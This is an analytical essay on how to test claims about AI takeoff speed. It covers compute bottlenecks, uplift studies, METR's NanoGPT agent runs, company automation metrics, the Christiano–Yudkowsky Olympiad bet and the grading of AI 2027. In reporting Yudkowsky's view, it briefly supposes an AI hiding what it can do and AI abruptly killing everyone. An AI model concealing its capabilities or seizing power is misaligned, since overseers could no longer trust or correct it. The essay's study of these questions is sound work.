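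The unit for experiment compute could then be hours on a standard chip per researcher per month. The count should exclude the computation that runs the AI researchers, because that computation supplies labour. Including it would make measured experiment compute grow whenever the company started more AI researchers.

"Limit" is the vaguest word in the claim. In the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, it means the exponent ρ is below zero. A precise version of the claim could set ρ to −0.4, the value Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, a hundredfold increase in research labour would then speed up progress about fourfold, compared with tenfold if ρ were zero.

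Nobody can hire a hundred times as many researchers for a test. But apart from the overall scale of the research, the formula depends only on the ratio of compute to labour, so an experimenter can create the same scarcity by taking compute away. This is how much of its normal output a team would keep, again with equal weights:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Output with a tenth of the compute | Output with a hundredth | Share of output that survives the further cut |
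|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 43% | 30% | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 24% | 4% | 16% |
| −1 | 0.50 | 18% | 2% | 11% |

The size of the drop in output is a poor test by itself, because it also depends on how much weight compute has today. Comparing the cut from full compute to a tenth with the cut from a tenth to a hundredth avoids this problem. If ρ is zero, both cuts remove the same proportion of the remaining output, whatever the weight. The second cut removes a larger proportion than the first if compute is a bottleneck, and a smaller one if labour can easily replace compute.

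The company should therefore write down before the experiment that the claim fails if the further cut does not remove a larger proportion of output. It should also write down how long the teams will have to adapt, since a team measured days after losing its chips will produce less than it could with more time to adjust. And it has to keep the teams from copying one another, because a team that uses results from better-equipped colleagues will seem to need less compute than it does.

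If equally well-funded teams typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7, the experiment would need about 130 teams at each of the three budgets to tell a ρ of −0.4 from zero with reasonable confidence. That is about 400 research teams in total, more than any AI company could spare.

Past data are easier to get, and some of them are evidence against the claim. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all of their records, and they mostly tested ideas on a single chip. They reported about 24 hours of work for each record METR asked about. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the labour for their 25 records would have cost about $90,000, so compute made up roughly 7 percent of the total cost.

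A defender can answer that the speedrun trains a tiny model in under two minutes, and that compute becomes scarce only in research on large models. This restriction is reasonable but narrows the claim, and the defender now has to say at what model size the scarcity begins. If the restricted claim is true, compute should also take a larger share of research costs in projects on larger models, which a company could check in its accounts.

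Data on the companies themselves are less helpful. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers for total compute and for near-frontier experiments. They also assumed that companies use a third as much compute for research as for training, whereas the 90-to-10 split in the OpenAI estimate implies nine times as much. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor everywhere would not change Whitfill and Wu's estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

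### Experiments that companies could run

Ho and Whitfill called for experiments such as assigning compute budgets to researchers at random. Companies normally give the most compute to the people they expect to use it best, so without random assignment, a record of budgets and results would mix up the effect of compute with the effect of talent.

Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, which would help show whether near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck. The Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model during training, was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun and is now widely used, but this one success is weak evidence because the people who cite it don't list the speedrun ideas that failed elsewhere. A fair test would include every improvement from a fixed period. Researchers would predict each one's gain at ten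 times the scale, then run them all at that scale.

They also proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better training data. Earlier studies compared published models, whose methods and data had changed together, but an experimenter can change one at a time. Suppose an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score with old data and 20 with new data, while a new method needs 50 with old data and 10 with new data. The better data then reduce the compute needed by a factor of five, and the better method reduces it by a factor of two.

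Whether a large role for data would make a software explosion less likely, as Ho and Whitfill thought, depends on where the data come from. Cunningham and colleagues report an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, but they distinguish filtering web text, which seems to give a one-time boost, from producing the material developers use after the main training run, which AI may be able to help with. If AI could help produce that material, progress in data would be part of the feedback loop, and the experiment would need a follow-up that measures how much AI speeds up data production.

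Outsiders can run many of these tests on small models, but the results matter most at the largest scale. Testing whether an improvement works in a frontier training run requires doing such a run. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that very few organisations can afford one, and that those few would have to use compute on methods they expect to fail. Outsiders can still train a series of increasingly large models and publish a prediction for each before running it. If the predictions hold at several sizes, they are some evidence about the next size up, though such extrapolations can go wrong, as the mistaken 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data did.

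Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to learn how far labour can replace compute, such as using AI agents instead of people. METR spent $10,000 on each of its longest agent runs, so 400 runs would cost at most $4 million, which an AI company can easily afford. The result would apply directly to AI systems that do research, but only to current ones, because an agent with few ideas gets little out of extra compute and a better one might get much more.

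Another test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would show how much weight each input has today but almost nothing about a ceiling, because the effect of doubling labour barely depends on ρ. Asking about a hundred times the researchers would distinguish between the rival values of ρ, but no manager has seen an increase that large, so the answers would be guesses about the point in dispute.

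Some of the missing evidence already sits in company records. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a wish list of data that companies could publish or collect. These are the items that bear most directly on the mechanisms:

| Data wanted | What it would help determine | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving | Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year |
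| Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing | Headcounts, estimates of compute for single years, and nothing on running AI researchers |
| Results of teams with random amounts of labour and compute | Whether compute is a bottleneck | Inconclusive estimates |
| Productivity gains from a more capable model | Strength of the feedback | Mostly workers' own estimates |
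| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Whether progress continues without larger training runs | One study, mainly of small models |

The spending figures would probably be the most useful for the effort of collecting them, because companies already keep them for budgeting and several of the calculations depend on them. They would also need a suitable price index, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages don't, so the same rise in spending can buy very different amounts of research.

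### What uplift studies measure

Uplift studies, which ask how much more people achieve with AI, bear on the feedback threshold.

The best-known study is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. As Fortune (2025) reported, 16 software developers with an average of five years' experience did 246 tasks on projects they already worked on. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took about a fifth longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

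The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but weak evidence about automated research in 2026, since it tested early-2025 tools on software that its users knew very well. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, it ran into selection problems, which it described in an update on the study; METR (2026) gives its plans for avoiding them. Some developers now dislike working without AI so much that it affects which tasks they bring to a study. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If developers hold back the tasks it helps with, the trial will find no gain, even though AI would cut the average time by a quarter.

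METR plans shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. It also plans to use better questionnaires and records of ordinary work, such as the roughly 4 percent of GitHub commits (saved code changes) that come from Anthropic's Claude Code. None of these fully replaces a randomised trial, because people who use AI heavily may differ from those who don't.

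METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It mainly asked how much more value they produced with AI, because a gain in value can differ from a gain in speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but if she wouldn't have built it by hand, the gain in value may be small. The respondents' estimates, from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depend on their own judgements of what they would have produced without AI, which they can't observe.

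Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they can't show whether coding was the bottleneck, because converting them into research output requires assuming how much coding limits research. Anthropic says that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a note for METR that under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than two for individual researchers. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If coding is a third of research and the substitution parameter ρ is zero, eight times as much code makes research twice as fast. If ρ is −1, as in Amdahl's law, research is only 1.4 times as fast.

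The feedback condition depends on the gain from a slightly better model, which even a perfect comparison of AI with no AI would not measure. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of extra capability, in which some people work with a newer model and others with an older one. If times for similar tasks typically vary by a factor of 2.7, detecting their threshold of 15 percent per ECI point between neighbouring models would take about 800 tasks, more than three times as many as in METR's 2025 trial. Between models five points apart, a gain of 15 percent per point compounds to a doubling, and about 35 tasks would be enough. However, an average over five points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point.

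Uplift studies of this kind cannot distinguish slow feedback from a shortage of compute. If researchers write code twice as fast but then wait for chips, the study measures a twofold uplift even though the company's models improve no faster.

### The price at which people become the better buy

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and humans are above it. Unlike a score on a fixed test, the measure accounts for compute, because it includes what the agent spends on experiments as well as its own running costs.

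To apply this to the NanoGPT speedrun, METR needed to know how much human effort an improvement takes. The contributors it interviewed had spent about 140 hours on six records that made training 9.8 percent faster in total. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes. Those estimates were about a third too low for the six records, so METR scaled them up. It settled on about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement in training speed.

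By that measure, Claude Opus 4.8 has an expenditure horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 has one of $2,300. With its first $3,300, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.3 percent faster, a gain that would have cost the same amount in human labour. Its gains then flattened out. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 have a horizon of zero. These values depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. At $1,000 per percent of speedup, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

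These runs are the best published test so far of the claim about experiment compute. The agents seem to have run short of good ideas while they still had plenty of chips. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them rearrangements of the same few settings, and the speedrun's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs." Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, compared with roughly 7 percent for the two human contributors, but this probably doesn't indicate a severe compute bottleneck. METR had given each agent constant access to 32 chips and thinks the agents used them wastefully. It judges that cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the best speed-up the agents reached.

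In earlier runs, METR had given agents one machine instead of four. With more chips, the agents spent their budgets about twice as fast and seemed slightly more ambitious. This was an informal impression, but the comparison is the right one. A planned version with several budgets would come close to the experiment described above.

The same study contains a rare measurement of how quickly research gets harder, which matters for the feedback threshold. While the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, the human effort behind each 1 percent improvement stayed about the same. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a φ of about 1, where steady effort produces steady exponential growth and even weak feedback from AI would make growth accelerate. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The estimate relies on people's memories and an AI model's guesses, and it leaves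 out the effort of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

METR's results also give a first indication of what Burtsev calls χ, the share of AI-made improvements that survive checking. Burtsev had no measurement of it. The maintainer would accept changes that account for about 60 percent of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent of the speed-up from GPT-5.5. He rejected the others mostly because they were tuned too closely to the contest's exact finishing line. A company could track its own AI-generated ideas in the same way, from the first experiment to the next model.

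The expenditure horizon doesn't measure how much people achieve together with agents, which is how companies mostly use them. It comes from one small problem, which developers may have trained their models on. The Decoder points out that it doesn't cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out later. If agents' returns ever stop falling faster than people's, there will be no crossing point to measure. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

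### What the companies count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Many concern human oversight, but several are relevant to bottlenecks and feedback.

The most direct measurement is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which should accelerate if the feedback is strong enough. But the metric doesn't show whether AI research, better data or larger training runs caused the change. It also doesn't measure the best performance anyone can reach, so efficiency could keep improving while the best performance stayed the same.

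Software that records how researchers spend their time would help identify bottlenecks. If it showed that people at a company had stopped writing code and now mostly waited for experiments, compute would be the likely constraint. If they mostly checked AI's work, the likely constraint would be AI's reliability. But time records can't show how hard people are thinking, and the mix of activities also changes when a company changes its priorities.

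How a company divides its compute between internal research and customers is another sign of automation. Running more AI agents for its own research might only mean the company is growing, but automation is the more likely explanation if internal use grows faster than customer use. The company could also be using its agents wastefully, as METR's agents used their chips.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work goes. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly but nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also helps with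 the rest, and it doesn't work instantly.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists similar figures that OpenAI has published, including the speed of experiments, the success rate of AI agents, and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

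Ramez Naam was more sceptical that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Naam's reading and Anthropic's index could both be right, because people can hand over more work as they come to trust the tools or learn to use them, even if the tools have become no better at the hardest parts. A flat score on real tasks counts against the claim that each new model is much better at research, but not against the claim that companies are automating more of it. A flat score would be stronger evidence if the tasks stayed the same from model to model and left plenty of room to improve.

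Measures of automation can miss thresholds. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that AI could take over almost all of AI research while one human activity, such as setting the direction, still held it back. Suppose research consists of 20 tasks, and the one that AI can't do takes a third of the time. With the other 19 automated, an index of the share of tasks automated stands at 95 percent, but research can be at most three times as fast as before. When AI learns the last task, that limit disappears, but the index rises by only five points. A company that tracks such an index should therefore also record which tasks remain and how long they take.

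There are also no agreed levels of these measures at which someone must act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which values would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy does describe a critical level, at which AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This is testable because it names a quantity and a level. For it to be useful as a warning, someone would have to work out which values of the other metrics would come before that level.

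### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus considers the idea that computers and software could make growth accelerate without limit, and derives early signs of this for the economy as a whole. In his supply-side version, this happens if information technology can easily replace labour. Capital then does more and more of the work, and growth speeds up because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers.

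We can check a prediction of the mechanism long before growth explodes. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of all income, and the amount of capital then grows tenfold relative to labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25, capital's share rises to 51 percent. If the elasticity is 0.8, the share falls to 27 percent, because the scarce labour becomes more valuable. The predicted changes go in opposite directions, so even rough statistics can help distinguish the two cases.

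Nordhaus checked several signs, including whether capital's share was rising, whether information technology made up more of the capital stock, and whether productivity growth was accelerating. Both shares had risen, as the mechanism requires, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His results predate today's AI systems, but more recent evidence on productivity is similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

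The economic statistics he used, like others, are of little use for studying a takeoff that begins inside a few AI companies. But one of his tests has a close equivalent inside those companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking compute as a share of a company's spending on AI research and development. As computing gets cheaper, that share should rise if compute and researchers can easily replace each other, and fall if they can't.

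A rising share of spending on compute also fits the opposite model. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, and these experiments get more expensive every year, a company that can't do without them will also spend a growing share of its money on compute. To separate the two explanations, the company would have to publish how many of these experiments it runs each year and what it spends on them.

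## Forecasts, bets and scoring before a takeoff happens

Until companies publish such figures, people judge takeoff theories largely by their proponents' forecasts. This works badly when rival theories agree about the near future. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff and someone who expects a sudden one can both predict that AI will write better code next year, and if it does, the result doesn't favor either theory. To compare the theories, they need an event that will be settled soon and to which they assign clearly different probabilities.

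In autumn 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events they could bet on before a takeoff and settled on only one, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

### A prediction about world output

Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling to end before the first two-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years.

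The criterion is precise enough to apply to an equation. Suppose world output follows Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 2, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 25 years, output goes to infinity in year 50. The first four-year doubling ends in year 46 and the first one-year doubling begins in year 48, so Christiano's prediction holds. If r is 3, the four-year doubling ends just as the one-year doubling begins. If r is higher, the one-year doubling begins first, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the curve is smooth.

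The example also shows how late the question would be settled, since even the eight-year doubling doesn't end until year 42. In a comment on their later bet, Christiano offered to bet on fast growth too, and suggested that Yudkowsky could win if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. He called this unsatisfying because he would have to pay out just before the end.

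Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed sharply about the criterion itself. Yudkowsky mainly expected output to grow about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as doubling output within a year, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. But he expected steady growth partly because regulators would keep useful AI off the market, and an AI might also hide what it can do. Growth could therefore stay at 5 percent even if AI improved smoothly, and the criterion would favor his view for reasons that have little to do with how AI improves.

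Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about 30 percent, so even if one happened, it would be limited evidence against his view. It would shift the odds by a factor of 3.3 towards someone who had been certain of a fast takeoff.

### What each view rules out beforehand

Some participants complained that Yudkowsky's view yields few distinctive predictions about what happens before the end. He expects more or less ordinary progress until then, so no run of correct forecasts of gradual progress would change his mind in time.

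Yudkowsky replied that he was expressing ignorance. When he said that a takeoff starting in 2022 wouldn't surprise him, he meant that he couldn't rule it out, and he invited anyone who found the world more predictable to make narrower forecasts and take the credit when they came true. This is partly fair, since accurate narrow forecasts score better than vague ones over time. But his uncertainty about the next few years is separate from his confidence about the eventual outcome. If narrower forecasts beat his year after year, that would show he should be less uncertain about ordinary progress, but it would hardly affect his claim about the outcome.

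He did offer one guess, that a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if somebody found the right way to train it. He wouldn't say when, so no failure could count against him. He also listed things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year and a single training run costing $10 trillion. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he expected the training run only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI.

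One of Christiano's predictions was more directly about how a takeoff would work. He thought it plausible that within five years, larger models and known techniques would produce a system that could propose and test improvements to itself, with judgement good enough to make slow progress. He compared such a system to a dumb kid, and put the probability at perhaps 10 percent overall and much higher if somebody made a serious effort. It seemed to him that Yudkowsky thought such a system unlikely without some missing ingredient.

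METR set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, and the best of them found small improvements and then ran out of ideas. They look much like weak automated researchers, and they arrived before strong ones, which is modest evidence for Christiano's view. The evidence would be stronger if Yudkowsky had stated his own probability and if the agents had been improving themselves instead of a small model.

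Christiano argues that progress is usually gradual in fields where many people work and a lot of money is at stake. One weakness, raised by a reader, is that this depends on how you define a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many had worked on flight if you count balloons and airships. If a small team suddenly built a far better AI by a new method, a defender could still keep the claim by treating the method as its own field, in which few people had worked.

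Christiano answered that a new method usually starts out worse than the existing ones and improves faster, so people can see it coming before it takes the lead. He thought methods that overtake everything without warning account for a small share of progress, however one measures it. People could test this without agreeing on a boundary by choosing a task, such as repairing software faults for under $10 each, and recording the results of every known method each quarter. Christiano would be wrong if new leaders regularly came from methods that had never appeared in the record.

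### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for some of the world's best school-age mathematicians, and only about a tenth of them won gold in 2025 (Davies, 2025). Yudkowsky had estimated at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of that year. Christiano first said less than 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8 percent after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He had noticed that four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold, and that AI would have four yearly chances to get an easy set.

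Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), with credit as a forecaster at stake. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad reached gold standard under the contest's time limits. The official challenge that inspired the bet also required the AI to be open-source, but Yudkowsky had excluded that condition because it was unrelated to ability.

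In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the olympiad had certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered and had graded its own. There was some confusion about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year, but it did not affect the outcome. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and a public betting market on the question resolved the same way.

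The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, which forecasters call one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of their trust, compared with 48 percent if no AI had won gold.

That calculation is better evidence about the two forecasters than about their theories, because both had spent only a few hours on the question. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the forecasts followed from the theories, and that otherwise both theories would imply about a 12 percent chance of a gold medal. The probability of a gold medal is then 13 percent on Yudkowsky's theory and 11 percent on Christiano's. The ratio falls to 1.2, and a reader who began 50 percent confident in Yudkowsky's theory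 moves to 54 percent. One commenter on the bet proposed a ratio of 1.05, which would move the same reader to 51 percent.

Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated theorem proving. But he also expected that it might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, a larger shift than one bit of evidence would justify. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on the slow, smooth scaling of models.

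The way AI reached gold weakens that reason. Google's earlier system had solved four of the six problems in 2024, reaching silver level a year before any AI reached gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems both companies' systems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved, and neither system solved it. It concluded that the systems had become more reliable but had shown no new ability. Christiano had also given an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, which is consistent with the 2025 result.

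An event that both sides consider unlikely makes a poor bet, because it usually won't happen, and its absence is very weak evidence for either side. If Yudkowsky's 16 percent is right, a bet on these terms yields an average of 0.05 bits of evidence, and it would take nearly 70 independent bets to reach odds of ten to one in his favor. If the two sides gave 70 and 30 percent instead, about seven bets would be enough. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets, but they couldn't find other clear disagreements that would be settled before a takeoff.

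### AI 2027 and its grades

A detailed scenario avoids part of this problem because it commits its authors to many forecasts at once. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, in which a fictional company fully automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The results varied widely:

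| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI can do with 80% success | A rapidly rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the curve |
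| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 | Well behind |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. The project averaged by category because 7 of its 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The result for a single measure also depends on whether one scores the share of the predicted gain or how late it came. On SWE-bench Verified, AI gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, found that AI reached the scores predicted for August 2025 only weeks late.

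In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead raised the grade to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The two grades therefore cover different questions, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI progress had caught up. They had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and that the public would see AI as a far more important issue than it did, and they reported both as misses.

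Grading by pace also makes the scenario hard to refute. If a measure rises more slowly than predicted, the scenario counts as late but still on track. The authors allow that events may take a different course, but they don't say how slow or how different progress would have to be before they stopped predicting a takeoff.

The project used the 65 percent figure to estimate that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which stretches the scenario's one-year takeoff to about a year and a half. But we can use the pace of 2025 only to estimate how quickly AI was approaching the point where the feedback is supposed to become strong, not how strong the feedback will be or whether it will be strong enough. The project adjusted the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff, but this adjustment also concerns how quickly AI reaches that point.

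### Whether the hits support the takeoff

Revenue was one of the scenario's best predictions, but a company's revenue can triple without AI speeding up any research. Suppose someone who believes in strong feedback had given a 50 percent chance to revenue of about $20 billion, and someone who rejects it had extrapolated the earlier growth and given 45 percent. The correct prediction would then raise a reader's confidence in strong feedback only from 50 to 53 percent. It is stronger evidence against the view that society will adopt AI slowly, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold.

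Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Respondents forecast a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 percent for the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* predicted revenue more accurately, but expecting fast-growing revenue to keep growing fast doesn't require a theory of takeoff.

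Accurate forecasts of several inputs can also hide an error in the one that matters most. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on an earlier forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year. According to the retrospective, the true figure was 200 percent, a large enough difference to make her date wrong. Compute growth was also mostly on pace with AI 2027, but that is equally weak evidence for the rest of the scenario.

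The speed-up of AI software research is the measure closest to the takeoff mechanism, and it was far behind AI 2027's schedule, with a grade of 17 percent. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, an AI 2027 co-author explained that the grade mostly reflected a revised estimate of the initial speed-up. When the scenario was written, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The team later estimated that AI helped researchers about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it did at the beginning. The low grade therefore doesn't mean that the speed-up grew slowly in 2025, but it does mean that the original estimate of the feedback started too high. A miss on this measure should count against the theory more than an accurate revenue forecast counts for it.

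### A curve that reaches infinity

AI 2027's dates relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extrapolated the time horizon to predict when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Part of the forecast assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last.

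In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a critique of this method. One objection was that a curve of this shape largely determines the answer before anyone adds data. Suppose the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Any number of doublings will then take less than 45 months in total. An AI that starts with 15-minute tasks reaches tasks of about a working year in 34 months. If it starts 64 times further back, with tasks of about 15 seconds, it takes 39 months. With a constant doubling time, starting that much further back would add 27 months instead of five.

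titotal also argued that the historical data didn't single out this curve, and that a graph the authors had circulated didn't match their model. The authors acknowledged the error in the graph and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. Their main reason was conceptual. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matches them at every length has no finite time horizon, and a steady exponential would never get there. This shows that the curve has to bend upwards at some point if AI is to match people, but the date depends on when it bends and how sharply, which the argument leaves open.

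The forecasts later moved by years. Lifland's median from the time-horizon method went from 2027 to 2029 in a May 2025 update. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the original April 2025 model had, and attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Because rebuilding the model can move the predicted date by years, the date is not a sharp test of the theory behind the model.

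By August 2026 the authors described the dispute over the curve's shape as a huge weakness, and they now give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guesses that uplift at AI companies is currently 2, that the excess over one doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. If current uplift is 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, full automation would take 44 months. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimate, full automation would take 13 months.

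This version could soon be shown wrong. If Kokotajlo's guesses are right, the speed-up should be threefold after five months and fivefold after ten, long before full automation. He was struck that extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

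Even so, all three methods predict only when AI will automate coding. In the model, takeoff comes afterwards, as AI also acquires research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and then improves itself. An August revision added the time it takes to retrain a model with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The revision corrected an omission and was not a response to anything observed about takeoff. Halstead then adjusted the results by hand. He put a six-month minimum on a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, in case the model had missed other steps that have to happen in sequence, and he shortened many of the longest ones because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making.

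Research taste is the part of the takeoff model that people can test first. In preliminary results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. If later models were no better at choosing experiments, that would be evidence against the predicted takeoff itself as well as its date.

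### Asking about the mechanism instead of the date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 its panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Such a date can't be used to judge which view of takeoff is right, because someone who expects decades of slow progress followed by an explosion in the last year can give the same date as someone who expects steady progress throughout.

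Intermediate predictions help test a forecast before its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6 percent and describes what would have to happen first. But missing these milestones may only mean that progress is slower than forecast. Predictions about what would follow if AI reached a certain ability can instead help test the proposed mechanism.

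METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The survey defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

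The definition is hard to meet. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year, or about 3 million-fold over the six years. Achieving the same growth in two years would require effective compute to grow about 1,700-fold a year. If training compute still grew fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow more than 400-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is five and a half times its old rate. Someone could therefore believe that progress will feed on itself and still expect it to be too slow to meet the definition.

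METR then asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only from 20 to 20.5 percent. This closed most of the gap between the groups, which suggests they had disagreed mainly about how soon AI could do such projects. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, barely changed the forecasts because many participants already expected one by 2027.

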